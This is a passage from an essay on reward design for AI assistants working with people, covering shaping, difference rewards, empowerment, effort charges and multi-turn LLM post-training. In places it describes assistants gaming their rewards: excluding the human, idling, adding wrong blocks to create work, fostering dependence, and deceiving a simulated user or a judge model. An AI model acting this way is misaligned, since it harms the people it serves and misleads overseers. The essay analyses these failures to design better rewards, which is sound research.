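to the reward for moving from s to s′. On the first step this adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). On the second step it adds γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), which becomes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) after discounting. The two γΦ(s₁) terms cancel, and the same happens at every later step, so over a long episode only −Φ(s₀) remains. Chance picks the starting state before the assistant does anything. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best.

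The potential can also depend on the hidden blueprint θ, since θ is also chosen at random at the start and the training program has access to it. If episodes can end early, the designer has to give final states a potential of zero, or the last term won't cancel. Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the task, any other change except rescaling the reward can make a worse policy look best.

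The wall bonus becomes harmless in this form. If Φ is 0.5 for each correct block standing, a finished wall has Φ = 5. Removing a block then adds 0.95 × 4.5 − 5 = −0.725 to the reward, and replacing it adds 0.95 × 5 − 4.5 = 0.25, or 0.2375 after discounting. The total is −0.4875, the same as for standing still for two steps. Shaping therefore gives the loop no advantage over standing still, and the assistant still loses the 0.05 deducted under the plain shared reward for removing and replacing a block.

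The same cancellation means that shaping alone can't make helping more rewarding than idling. Suppose a designer sets Φ to minus the number of blocks still missing and uses F as the entire reward. An idle assistant and a perfect one then both end up with a return of exactly 10, although the perfect one receives more on the first step (10 − 0.95 × 8 = 2.40, against 10 − 0.95 × 9 = 1.45). A pair that never places a block also gets a return of 10, because it receives 0.5 per step for ever. The 1.02-point advantage of perfect help over idling therefore has to come from the reward to which the designer adds the shaping.

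Shaping can still change how fast an assistant learns and what it tries first. Eric Wiewiora showed that, for learners that keep a table of value estimates, shaping has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to the starting estimates. The practical gain varies. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a humanoid robot learning to run, found that potential-based shaping sped up learning only marginally. Its main advantage was being much easier to tune than ordinary extra rewards.

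### When the human model is learning too

The argument so far assumes a fixed human policy. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extends it to several agents that learn at once. If the other agents' policies stay fixed, shaping still shifts one agent's return by a constant, so it doesn't change the game's *Nash equilibria*, the combinations of policies from which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

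A game can have several equilibria, though, and shaping can affect which one the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a game where one agent first chooses between a safe option, which earns 9, and a risky one. If the agent takes the risky option, both agents then pick one of two actions, and they earn 10 if the actions match and lose 10 if they don't. The researchers trained pairs of agents for 100,000 episodes and repeated each experiment 100 times.

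| Extra reward | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Best outcome 72% of the time |
| Potential that favours matching | Best outcome 100% of the time |
| Potential that favours mismatching | Safe option, never the best outcome |
| Mismatching rewarded outside the potential form | Mismatched actions |

With a badly chosen potential, the agents got 9 when they could have got 10, but even then they didn't learn to mismatch, because mismatching was never an equilibrium.

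An idle assistant is in a similar position to the agents that choose the safe option. Agents that pick at random earn 0 on average from the risky option, so they have good reason to avoid it until they learn to coordinate. If a designer trains the assistant and the human model together, a poor potential could steer both towards policies in which the human expects no help and the assistant gives none.

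The designer might also want to base the potential on something that improves during training, such as a prediction of the blueprint. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, point out that earlier proofs assumed fixed potentials. The terms still cancel within an episode if the program subtracts the same potential on leaving a state that it added on entering.

### Crediting the difference the assistant makes

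Sunehag and colleagues trace difference rewards to work by Tumer and Wolpert. Over a whole episode, an assistant's difference reward is

Δ(πᴿ) = J(πᴴ, πᴿ) − J(πᴴ, idle).

If the human's policy is fixed, the second term doesn't depend on πᴿ, so any policy that maximises Δ also maximises J. In the wall example, a perfect assistant scores 9.05 − 8.03 = 1.02, an idle one scores 0, and one that places a single wrong block and then stops scores −0.40. An assistant that shuts the human out and builds everything itself also scores 0, though it would rank first under the own-action reward.

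The subtraction can make the signal less noisy. A training program that has the blueprint can run the human model alone on the same wall and subtract the result, which removes the variation caused by differences in wall length. But if the human model acts partly at random, separate runs will also differ by chance, so the subtraction adds some noise.

Subtracting the idle result keeps the best policy unchanged only if the comparison includes everything the human would do for the rest of the episode. Subtracting it one step at a time, using R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ) − R(s, aᴴ, nothing), can change the best policy because the baseline is no longer constant. It depends on the state s, which the assistant's earlier actions helped to produce. In the wall example, the subtraction leaves only Rᴿ, the own-action reward, which gives the assistant an incentive to exclude the human.

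Potential-based shaping can do this and still give feedback on every step. Let Φ(s) be the return the human would earn alone from state s. If the assistant stands idle, the human's next block earns 1 and leads to the state already assumed in Φ(s), so the shaped reward R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is exactly 0. With ten blocks missing, a correct block from the assistant brings the shaped reward to 0.37 and a wrong one to −0.40. These are the same changes in return as under the shared reward, but the assistant receives them at once instead of over the human's next ten steps. Over the whole episode, perfect help still adds up to 1.02.

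Ayvaz and colleagues use nearly this construction for their simulated road users. Their potential is based on the reward the other agents would collect if one agent disappeared, and a neural network learns to estimate it from extra simulations. They report that this works considerably better for causing crashes than local rewards or a plain global reward. Their program can simulate what the other road users would do because it controls all of them except the car under test, but a designer can't do that with a person.

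### What the human would have done

A recording of a person working with an assistant doesn't show what the person would have done without it. Suppose the assistant places a wrong block and the human removes it on the next step. If a designer replays the human's recorded actions without the assistant, the human wastes a step trying to remove a block that was never there. The replay earns 7.67 and the real episode 7.62, so the assistant loses only 0.05 for its mistake. The true loss is 0.40, because a human working alone would have spent that step building.

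Estimating the true difference therefore takes a model of how the human reacts to what they see. Similarly, Sunehag and colleagues say that difference rewards for teams of agents are easy to learn from but can be impractical, because they require knowledge of the system's state.

Errors in the human model matter less if the designer uses the model in a potential, Φ. The shaping terms cancel regardless of Φ's values, so a poor model of the human working alone may slow learning but won't change which policy is best. But errors in the human model that the assistant trains with can change the best policy, because that model determines how the human responds to help.

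A baseline that the designer keeps re-measuring can also reward the assistant for making the person dependent on it. Suppose a person gets used to help and starts leaving the roof to the assistant. The estimate of what they would achieve without help falls, so the assistant gets more credit for building the same roof.

### Baselines inside the learning algorithm

Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA), a method by Foerster and colleagues, keeps the shared reward and makes the comparison inside the learning algorithm. As Ayvaz and colleagues describe it, a central network called a *critic* learns the value Q of each combination of actions. The algorithm then holds the other agents' actions fixed and averages over what the agent in question might have done. For an assistant, the resulting *advantage* is

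A = Q(s, aᴴ, aᴿ) − Σₐ π(a) Q(s, aᴴ, a),

where π(a) is the assistant's current probability of choosing action a. The sum doesn't depend on the action the assistant actually took, so subtracting it leaves the average direction of learning unchanged. The probabilities always add up to 1, which means that raising one lowers the others by the same total, and a number subtracted from every action's value has no net effect.

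Suppose the assistant can guess a first block correctly 60% of the time but builds on only one step in a hundred. Guessing once and then idling is worth 8.09, and idling is worth 8.03. After the subtraction, guessing has an advantage of about 0.06 and idling has almost exactly 0, so the difference is no longer small next to the human's 8 points.

The critic still has to learn that guessing is worth 8.09. An assistant that rarely builds gives it few examples to learn from, so this remedy reduces noise without making the assistant try more actions. Q also depends on the human's later reactions, so the critic can only be as accurate as the human model used in the training episodes.

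### Splitting the value or the credit

Value decomposition, which Sunehag and colleagues used to counter lazy agents, also leaves the reward unchanged. It splits the estimate of future reward into a sum of parts, one per agent. After training, each agent can choose the action with the highest value in its own part, because this also maximises the sum.

During an assistant's training, the human's part of the estimate could use the blueprint, since only the assistant's part is needed later. The human's part could then account for most of the 8 points that the human earns on the wall. The objective stays the same, but the estimate can be wrong when the two players' contributions aren't additive.

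Suppose two learners have to carry a table. They earn 1 if both lift and lose 1 if only one lifts, because the table tips. When the partner lifts 90% of the time, lifting is worth 0.8 on average, and the assistant's part of the split value can represent this correctly. But if both start out lifting only 10% of the time, lifting is worth −0.8 to each of them, and both learn to leave the table where it is. Pairing the assistant with a human model that already lifts reliably solves this problem, but splitting the value does not.

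Another approach gives the team reward only to agents that helped cause it, as in the hunting game described earlier. Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023), in *Causality Detection for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also test this in a game where four agents chop down trees, some of which need several agents at once. An agent receives the reward only if it had a tree in view just before the tree fell and could see enough agents to chop it. Independent learners trained this way eventually did as well as a method with centralised training, while those that always received the team reward did not.

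Writing such rules requires knowing the task well, so the researchers also trained a program to detect the causal links. It was right 67% of the time in the tree game and 68% in the hunting game. Most of its errors gave credit to agents that hadn't earned it, which is less harmful than withholding it from agents that had.

However, being close to a result is weak evidence of having caused it. Under a rule like this, an assistant that stood near the wall and watched the human build would collect the reward, while one that helped by fetching materials from out of view would get nothing. The filter can therefore change which policy is best.

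### Rewards that change during training

A designer can also use an imperfect reward early in training and replace it later. Carroll, Shah and colleagues did this in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), using a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two players cook and deliver soup for a shared reward. They added small rewards for intermediate steps, such as putting an onion in a pot, and steadily reduced them to zero during training, leaving only the original reward.

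In Minecraft, Laidlaw and colleagues faded out the block-placing loss in a similar way. Over the same 2 million steps, they cut the weight of a bonus for varied actions from 3 to 0.01, so that the assistant explored more at the beginning. But they kept the own-action reward throughout and don't report a run in which the assistant went back to the shared reward.

Such a run could use the mixed reward (1 − α)R + αRᴿ and lower α from 1 to 0. In the wall example, the assistant has an incentive to exclude the human at some stage of the job unless α is below 0.05. If α falls at a constant rate, this incentive disappears only in the last twentieth of the schedule. The designer should therefore keep training for a good while after α reaches 0.

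The schedule might work because an assistant needs the same skills under both rewards. An assistant that has learned to read the blueprint from the human's actions, but also to shut the human out, earns 8.03 under the shared reward. It can gain 1.02 by no longer shutting the human out. An assistant that has only learned to stand idle could gain as much, but it would have to learn to read the blueprint from the human's actions and to build. This argument comes from the wall example, and the own-action reward might fail to get the assistant to start building.

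A schedule guarantees only that the final training reward is the right one. If learning has already stalled, or the assistant has almost stopped trying new actions, its final policy may still be adapted to the earlier reward.

### Making wrong help cheap

An assistant that waits because mistakes lower the reward might act sooner if the human could ignore a mistake. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) studies a model called the *helper action MDP*. For every action the human can take, the assistant has a matching helper action. If the assistant offers help with something the human considers a good next move, the human accepts it and the pair earns a reward of 1. Otherwise the human carries on with their own choice and the pair earns 0.

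One example is a helper that opens doors for someone walking through a building, where opening the wrong door has no downside for the person. Another is a program that suggests folders when someone saves a file. A correct suggestion saves a few clicks, and the user can ignore incorrect ones.

In the wall-building task, the assistant could propose a block and place it only if the human accepts. An untrained assistant's random placements lower the shared return by about 0.25 on average. If ignoring a proposal doesn't lower the return, random proposals raise the return by 0.07, so early training no longer pushes the assistant towards idleness, even with the same reward.

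Fern and Tadepalli also show that, in their model, a simple rule limits how many offers the human rejects. The assistant keeps a list of the goals that fit everything the human has done so far and offers the action that suits the largest share of them, weighted by their initial probabilities. Each time the human rejects an offer, the total probability of the goals on the list falls by at least half, so after n rejections it is at most 1/2ⁿ. The true goal is always on the list, so the number of rejections can't exceed log₂(1/p), where p is the initial probability of the true goal. With 1,024 equally likely goals, the human rejects at most ten offers, however long the task is.

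The guarantee is much weaker for a problem like Minecraft. With 10⁴⁰⁰ equally likely goals, it would allow about 1,330 rejections, several times the number of blocks that a person places or breaks to build a house. Real houses are far from equally likely, which would lower the number of rejections. The rule also relies on the human never making a mistake, because a single one could remove the true goal from the list.

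In practice, a person usually has to spend time reading a suggestion before rejecting it. If reading one takes a tenth of a step on the ten-block wall, a first proposal is worth making only when it has at least an 11% chance of being right. That is still far below the 52% the assistant needs before it places a block unasked.

### The remedies side by side

The last column shows whether the policy that was best under the shared reward remains the best.

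| Remedy | How it works | What it needs | Best policy unchanged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for idling | Makes waiting cost more than a doubtful guess | A count of idle steps | No, it encourages wrong blocks and pointless activity |
| Potential-based shaping | Gives earlier feedback on progress | A potential for every state, with zero for final states | Yes |
| Difference from an idle assistant, whole episode | Removes the human's expected score | A model of the human working alone | Yes, if the baseline is fixed |
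| Difference from an idle assistant, each step separately | Removes the human's reward on that step | The reward for doing nothing | No, on the wall it equals the own-action reward |
| Counterfactual baseline (COMA) | Compares each action with the assistant's average action | A critic that can value untried actions | Yes |
| Value decomposition | Learns a separate value for each player's actions | Contributions that roughly add up | Yes, but the learned values may be wrong |
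| Reward only for agents that caused the result | Withholds credit from bystanders | Rules or a program to detect causes | Not always |
| Schedule that ends at the shared reward | Starts with a signal that is easier to learn from | Enough training after the switch | Yes for the final reward, but learning may not get there |
| Help the human can ignore | Removes most of the cost of a wrong guess | A way to offer help, and a human who accepts good offers | No, because the task changes and offering help early becomes worthwhile |

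## Counting the human's effort and wish to take part

A reward can count what the human's actions achieve, how much effort they take, or both. The shared reward in the wall example counts only what they achieve, although people often ask for help because they want to do less. Adding a penalty for the human's effort gives the assistant a stronger reason to help. If the penalty is too high, the assistant does best by taking over the whole job, which may suit someone sorting old files but not someone building a model house for fun.

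### Help as a saving of effort

In the hidden-goal model of Fern and colleagues, the reward depends on the actions of both the person and the assistant. Most of the rewards in their experiments are negative, so the assistant's aim is to get the person to the goal with the smallest total penalty.

In one experiment, a player walked across a grid to fetch wood, food or gold and had to open a door to enter each square. Opening a door carried a penalty of 1 for the player and none for the assistant. The assistant never chose to wait, because opening a wrong door was penalized no more than opening none. Twelve graduate students played the game, and with two versions of the assistant they needed 55% and 51% fewer actions on average. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%. Two other tests of the model followed.

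In a cooking game, the player couldn't ignore what the assistant did, so the researchers barred it from pouring ingredients because nobody could undo that. One version of the assistant waited to act until a recipe was much more likely than the rest, and saved 54% of the player's actions. A version that acted sooner saved 64%.

The third test used records of people opening or saving files 810 times in a hierarchy of 226 folders. The assistant suggested three folders and took the user straight to the first. The reward was minus the number of clicks, so it was 0 if the first suggestion was correct and -1 if the second or third was. Fern and colleagues simulated the user, who accepted a suggestion if it shortened the route and otherwise navigated manually by the best route.

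| Folders the assistant could suggest | Suggests once | Suggests again after each click |
|---|---|---|
| Those used before, and the folders above them | 1.37 clicks | 1.34 clicks |
| All folders | 1.32 clicks | 1.23 clicks |

The Windows default took 2.6 clicks. The assistance model needed about 10% fewer clicks than an existing program that treated the problem as a single prediction. Most of the saving over Windows came from predicting folders well, which the older program already did. The click count leaves out the time it takes to read three suggestions, and a real user might click less efficiently than the simulated one.

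Fern and colleagues accept that, under this objective, it makes sense for the assistant to try to replace the user completely if it can do everything the user can and its actions carry a negligible penalty compared with the user's. The assistant would still have to work out the goal first.

### A charge on the wall

Suppose the designer of the wall task subtracts c points every time the human places or removes a block. The assistant knows the blueprint, its own actions carry no penalty, and the human stops working as soon as the assistant offers to finish. The discount factor is still 0.95.

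An idle assistant now gets 8.03(1 − c), because the human lays all ten blocks and the charge applies to each. If the two share the whole wall, the return is 9.05 − 4.52c. Helping therefore adds 1.02 + 3.50c, so a charge of 0.2 raises the gain from 1.02 to 1.72. Without discounting, perfect help used to add nothing to the return, and now it adds 5c.

An assistant that builds everything itself gets 8.03 whatever the charge c is, which beats sharing the work on the whole wall once c is above about 0.23. But the best plan is usually for the human to help at first and stop partway.

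| Charge c | Assistant idle | Wall shared to the end | Assistant builds it all | Best plan | Blocks missing when the human stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.03 | 9.05 | 8.03 | 9.05 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7.22 | 8.60 | 8.03 | 8.64 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 6.42 | 8.14 | 8.03 | 8.32 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 6.02 | 7.92 | 8.03 | 8.19 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 4.82 | 7.24 | 8.03 | 8.03 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 4.52 | 8.03 | 8.03 | 10 |

With m blocks missing, one more block from the human is worth 1 − γᵐ⁻¹, which is 0.37 for ten blocks and 0.05 for two. This is the same as the value of a single correct block from an otherwise idle assistant. The human should keep building only while the charge for each block is below this value. If the charge is above 0.37, the best plan has the human do nothing from the start. That limit would rise to 0.50 if each of the assistant's actions also carried a charge of 0.2, perhaps for computing time. Without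 discounting, finishing sooner has no value, so with any charge it is best for the human to do nothing.

These sums are the same as those for the reward that gave the human's part a reduced weight. Each human action on this wall earns exactly 1, so subtracting c leaves 1 − c, the same as multiplying by 1 − c. When c is 1, the human's actions contribute nothing and the result is the own-action reward.

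The match no longer holds when the human makes mistakes. Suppose the human removes a correct block and the assistant puts it back. Under the own-action reward, the assistant gains 0.95. With a charge of one point for the human's effort, the removal subtracts 1 for the lost block and 1 for the effort, so the total is −2 + 0.95 = −1.05. The charge therefore gives the assistant a reason to prevent the mistake, whereas the own-action reward lets it gain from the mistake.

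The two rewards also differ in meaning. An assistant that takes over because of the own-action reward earns points that benefit no one. If c accurately measures how much the person dislikes the work, taking over is the help they wanted. Whether taking over helps therefore depends on c, which the designer has to estimate for the particular person and task. The same person may, for example, be glad to hand over the foundations but want to build the roof.

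A charge helps an assistant less while it is still learning. Setting c = 0.2 raises the value of a correct first block from 0.37 to 0.50, but it also raises the loss for a wrong one from 0.40 to 0.52. For a random first block that is right one time in five, the average loss rises from 0.25 to 0.32. This larger loss could worsen the assistant's early drift toward inaction.

If the designer is worried about the clean-up, a penalty on removals alone is more precise. With a penalty of 0.5 per removal, a wrong first guess reduces the reward by 0.88, and the assistant should be 70% sure, rather than 52%, before it places a block without being asked. Ordinary building isn't penalized, so sharing the wall is still the best plan.

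### Shared control of a robot arm

In *shared autonomy*, a person steers a robot with a joystick and a program adds its own corrections. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, gave the program a cost with two parts:

cost = cost to the user + (a − u)²,

where u is the movement the user commands and a is the movement the robot makes. The second part penalizes the robot for departing from the command, because earlier studies suggested that people like to stay in control.

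In a simplified version with one direction of movement, suppose each unit of speed towards the goal reduces the future penalty by b points. The robot then chooses its speed a to maximise ba − (a − u)², where u is the speed the user commands, which gives a = u + b/2. It adds the same push whatever the user does, so it keeps moving when the user lets go of the joystick. If there are two equally likely goals, one to the left and one to the right, the pushes towards them cancel out. If both lie ahead, the robot can move forward without knowing which one the user wants.

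The user cost in the experiment depended only on how far the robot's hand was from its target, so despite its name, it did not include the user's effort. To estimate future costs, Javdani and colleagues also assumed that the user would stop giving commands and the robot would finish alone.

They compared this system with a simpler one that guessed a single goal and helped only when the hand was close to a target. Ten people with experience in robotics used both systems to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. The participants were faster with the new system (p = 0.006) and moved the joysticks less (p = 0.021), but they leaned towards the simpler one, with an average preference of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (the simpler system) to 7 (the new one). This preference was not statistically significant, and with ten people only a strong preference would have been.

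The way people used the arm explains some of the disagreement. Some who liked the new system let it do most of the task and gave only enough input to steer it to the right object. Those who preferred the simpler one often pushed against the robot's movements, and one said the robot seemed to have a mind of its own. The same reward saved effort for both groups, but it did so by taking away control that the second group valued.

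Javdani and colleagues had expected otherwise, since earlier studies had found people willing to give up control for speed. They suggested learning a separate cost function for each user. In a short follow-up, *Minimizing user cost for shared autonomy* (2016), Javdani, Bagnell and Srinivasa argued that systems which treat the user and the program as independent decision-makers are often frustrating, and proposed modelling how each responds to the other.

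### Whether people want to be spared the work

A larger experiment tested whether people prefer the partner that achieves the most. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, recruited 300 people online and analysed the results of 287. Each participant played a game with a computer agent in which both chased moving targets worth up to 15 points and tried to get the highest joint score. A target disappeared once either player caught it. The screen showed at most five targets in one condition and at most 15 in the other.

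The researchers wrote five agents, all based on a program that plans the best route through up to three targets:

- *Ignorant* takes no account of what the human is doing.
- *Omit* leaves alone any target that the human is heading for or will catch on the way.
- *Divide* does the same and also stays out of the human's half of the area.
- *Delay* behaves like Omit but pauses before choosing each new target.
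- *Bottom-Feeder* behaves like Omit but goes for the targets worth least.

Each participant played with two of the five agents in both conditions and said which they preferred. The table shows how often participants chose each agent over the other one they played with.

| Agent | Few targets | Many targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | 50% | 54% |
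| Bottom-Feeder | 67% | 44% |

Ignorant caught the most targets itself, and its human partners scored worst. With few targets, Ignorant's teams had the best joint score, just ahead of Omit's. With many targets, Omit's teams were slightly ahead, though the difference could be chance. So consideration for the human lowered the team's score little or not at all, and people liked it much more.

Mayer and colleagues then looked for what predicted people's choices. The gap between the human's and the agent's scores had a noteworthy effect, but neither score did on its own. People preferred agents that left the contributions more equal, and they minded falling behind the agent more than getting ahead of it. When there were few targets, people also disliked agents that caught targets the human was already chasing. These objective measures together predicted only 62% of choices, while participants'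 ratings, such as whether the agent had felt like a teammate, predicted more than 80%.

This is good evidence that a high joint score isn't enough to make people want a partner. It is weaker evidence about how much work people want to do, because the participants had come to play a game, they were paid the same whatever happened, and no agent offered to let them rest. Someone with a chore to do, such as renaming 400 files, might be very happy with Ignorant.

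A similar result comes from Hanabi, a card game in which players stack cards in order without seeing their own hands and can give each other only a few kinds of hint. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, studied 241 people and found that the team's final score only weakly predicted which agents they liked. Measures such as how varied an agent's actions were, and how well it played with other programs, were better predictors. The researchers hope to use such measures in training rewards, since a program can calculate them without asking anyone. A correlation across eight agents is weak support for this, because an agent trained to score well on a measure could do so in ways that people dislike.

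A designer could encourage the assistant to leave the human something to do by turning the charge into a bonus, b, for each block the human places or removes, but this can reward the assistant for doing too little or creating unnecessary work. When b is above 0.29, the assistant scores higher by standing idle than by sharing the work on the wall. When b is above about 0.05, it gains by adding a wrong block to the finished wall for the human to remove, and it can repeat this for as long as the human tolerates it.

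Subtracting points for inequality works better in the wall example. If the reward falls by 0.1 for each block of difference between the two final totals, sharing equally still earns 9.05, while idling and taking over both drop to 7.03. But the same penalty would push a fast assistant to slow down beside a slow human. Delay did roughly that, and people chose it only about half the time, less often than Omit in both conditions. They seem to have cared more about having a partner that kept out of their way than about equal totals in themselves.

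### Making the human better at the task

Some people want to do the work because they want to learn how. An assistant that minimises their effort will then take away the practice they need. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, reward a coach for how well the learner would do without it. If z is the learner's skill, from 0 to 1, the coach's reward in state s is

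V(s, z) = E[ Σₖ γᵏ r(sₖ, aₖᴴ) ],  with the coach doing nothing from now on,

where r is the ordinary reward for the task. The learner, by contrast, wants the best performance now, with whatever help is available. Since the two have different rewards, Wang and colleagues say that this is not an assistance game.

That follows from how the learner's reward is defined. A person who signs up for lessons presumably wants to improve, and if the hidden goal included future skill, the coach and the learner could share one reward. Separate rewards are more realistic for a learner who means to practise but takes an easier option when offered one.

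The reward V takes a lot of computation because it requires simulating what would happen after the coach left. In training, Wang and colleagues replace it with the change in skill at each step, zₜ − zₜ₋₁. Without discounting, these changes telescope, as the rewards on the wall did, and their sum is the final skill minus the starting skill. The replacement still trains the coach toward the intended goal as long as more skilled learners do at least as well alone as less skilled ones.

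Training requires the value of z, so it uses simulated learners. A learner's skill can rise after a success, especially if the learner is a beginner, or after a failure, especially if the learner is more advanced. At each moment the coach mixes the learner's command with an expert program's, giving the expert's command a weight λ that ranges from 0, where the learner flies alone, to 1, where the expert has full control.

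Wang and colleagues tested the coach on 33 people learning to race a simulated drone through gates. Eleven trained with the new coach, eleven with one that reduced its help on a fixed schedule, and eleven with one that intervened only as much as needed to keep the flight safe. Everyone flew two laps alone before and after about 40 minutes of training.

| Coach | Reduction in lap time | Fewer failures per lap |
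|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for the learner's skill | 27.9% (p = 0.005) | 3.5 (p < 0.001) |
| Fixed schedule | 11.3% (p = 0.21) | 2.0 (p = 0.027) |
| Least possible help | 6.2% (p = 0.62) | 1.1 (p = 0.38) |

Learners with the new coach clearly improved. The evidence that they improved more than the others is weaker, with p-values between 0.09 and 0.16 for the direct comparisons. The paper treats its hypothesis of larger gains as supported, which overstates the evidence. No group practised without a coach, so some of the improvement may come from 40 minutes of flying. The test was at the end of the session, so it can't show how long the skill lasts.

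The objective is still worth adding where people want to learn. It is harder to design for than a penalty on human effort, because skill can't be observed directly and the coach's training depends on assumptions about how people acquire it.

### Rewarding what the human is able to do

All of these rewards require some knowledge of the task or the goal. Another family of methods rewards the assistant for the human's *empowerment*, which measures how much the human's actions can affect what happens next. The usual definition is

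𝓔(s) = max I(Aᴴ; S′ | s),

where Aᴴ is the human's next action or series of actions, S′ is the state that follows, and I is their *mutual information*, the number of bits that one reveals about the other. The maximum is over all the ways the human could choose. If actions have fully predictable effects, empowerment is simply the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the human can reach.

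Suppose the human can reach ten spots on the wall, and in one step can place or remove a block at any of them, or wait. There are 11 possible results, so the human's empowerment is 3.46 bits. If the assistant stops the human from acting, only one result is possible and empowerment falls to 0, so this reward discourages exclusion even though it doesn't refer to blueprints. It also encourages the assistant to fetch blocks. A human facing an empty wall with no block in hand can only fetch one or wait, which is 1 bit, and handing them a block raises this to 3.46 bits.

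But the figure of 3.46 bits is the same for a bare wall, a finished one and one with every block in the wrong place. Over a single step, an assistant rewarded only for empowerment gains nothing by building. Longer horizons can change this, because a finished staircase gives access to new places, but the reward still counts the ability to ruin a house as much as the ability to complete it.

In *AvE*, Yuqing Du and colleagues (2020) applied empowerment to assistance to avoid the failures that come from guessing the wrong goal or leaving the true one off the list of candidates. Empowerment is hard to calculate for continuous movement, so their program instead simulates random actions from the present state and measures how widely the final states are spread. They added this measure to the ordinary reward instead of replacing it, which answers part of the objection about useless options. They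 tested the method with people landing a simulated spacecraft under shared control.

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Myers and colleagues made the approach practical for larger problems. They measure how much the actions the human takes, rather than the most informative ones possible, reveal about states further in the future. If a human picks left or right with equal probability and the house always ends up on the chosen side, the action carries one bit of information about where the house will be, but it carries none if the assistant builds on the left regardless. Myers and colleagues train one predictor of the future that sees the human's action and one that doesn't, and reward the assistant for the difference between them. They also prove that high empowerment guarantees a certain level of reward, under assumptions about how widely human goals vary and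 how sensibly people pursue them. This addresses the objection that empowerment ignores goals, but only on average, and a particular person who wants one particular house may still get little from having many options.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to programming assistants. Its premise is that a human gives up little control when the assistant writes predictable text, and a lot when it makes a real decision. The method uses a language model to estimate how probable each continuation of existing code is. It then trains the assistant to write the longest stretch whose combined probability stays above a threshold, and to stop there. For example, if the threshold is 0.3 and successive pieces of text have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6, the assistant writes the first three, whose combined probability is 0.36, and stops before the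 fourth, which would lower it to 0.22. Training needs no human ratings and no reward for finishing the program.

In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative (p = 0.015). It made 38% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them at a 31% higher rate. With simulated programmers working on hard problems, it raised the success rate by an average of 192% over an assistant trained by imitation. The human study is small, but like the target-chasing experiment, it found that people liked a partner that left the important choices to them. The method treats predictable choices as unimportant, but a line that most programmers would write can still be wrong for a particular program.

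A more serious objection is that rewarding an assistant for one person's empowerment can harm other people. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tests this in small grid worlds with two humans and an assistant rewarded for empowering one of them. The assistant often reduced the other person's influence and reward, for example where giving one person more room left less for the other. Rewarding the assistant for empowering both reduced the harm, but the person it was meant to help then earned less.

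## Rewards for language-model assistants over many turns

A designer faces the same choice of rewards when a language model works with someone on an essay or a program. The user's messages and edits are the human's actions, and the model's replies are the assistant's actions. A shared reward scores the finished text they produce together. RLHF usually relies on ratings of single replies, which are closer to the own-action reward because they score what the assistant has just written, regardless of what the user does next.

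Suppose someone asks for a speech without naming the occasion. The assistant could ask what the occasion is, which takes the user 20 seconds to answer, or it could guess and write a draft. A wrong draft takes the user four minutes to read and correct. If the guess has a 30% chance of being wrong, guessing takes up 72 seconds of the user's time on average, so asking is better. Asking remains better as long as the chance of a wrong guess is above about 8%. An annotator who rates only the first reply doesn't see how much time the user spends afterward, and may well prefer a polished speech to a question.

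### Where the comparison with the wall fails

The own-action return adds up all of the assistant's future actions, so it can reward the assistant for keeping the human away from the wall. A rating of one reply doesn't count later actions, so the assistant gains nothing by securing more work for later. The assistant may still take over by settling in one long reply what the user would have liked to decide in stages.

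A chat model has to answer whenever the user writes, so it can't idle. The closest it can come is a reply that agrees with the user and adds little.

The reward also rarely splits into one part for the user and one for the assistant, because the result depends on both, as with the table that moves only if both players lift it. Most of the user's messages supply information rather than finished work. Each block the human adds to the wall is progress, but a third message explaining the same request is mostly effort, so a penalty for the human's effort matters more in conversation. The wall example better fits a shared document in which the user writes some of the paragraphs.

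### The proposal for post-training

Laidlaw and colleagues end their Minecraft paper with a proposal for post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on raw text into an assistant. The game would have these parts:

- The user and the assistant take turns writing messages until the user ends the conversation. The state is everything written so far.
- The reward parameters θ are a written description of a task, taken from a large collection. For programming, they could be a set of tests that the code should pass.
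- A second language model plays the user and knows the task. Fine-tuning on real conversations could make it more realistic.
- At the end, a judge model that sees the task description decides whether the assistant completed it, or a program runs the tests.

This would reward a clarifying question whenever the answer leads to a better result. If the tests are hidden from the simulated user, the assistant also has a reason to look for bugs that the user would never notice. Convincing the user that a broken program works earns nothing unless the judge is convinced too. The judge could be misled, however, because it reads a conversation that the assistant partly wrote. Laidlaw and colleagues claim only that the assistant would have less incentive to deceive. Tests are harder to influence through conversation, though they can be incomplete.

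The outline has no separate penalty for taking up the user's time. Without such a penalty or a discount factor below 1, a program that works after one exchange scores the same as one that works after ten rounds of corrections. The idle and perfect assistants both scored 10 in the wall example for the same reason.

Researchers have already built most of these parts. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) combines a hidden goal, a simulated user and a score for the whole conversation. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the proposal. Its simulated user and judges see a summary of what the user wants, while the assistant sees only the conversation. But the judges grade the quality of the replies instead of simply checking whether the task is complete. Both projects use standard training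 algorithms, without AssistanceZero's search.

### How CollabLLM scores a reply

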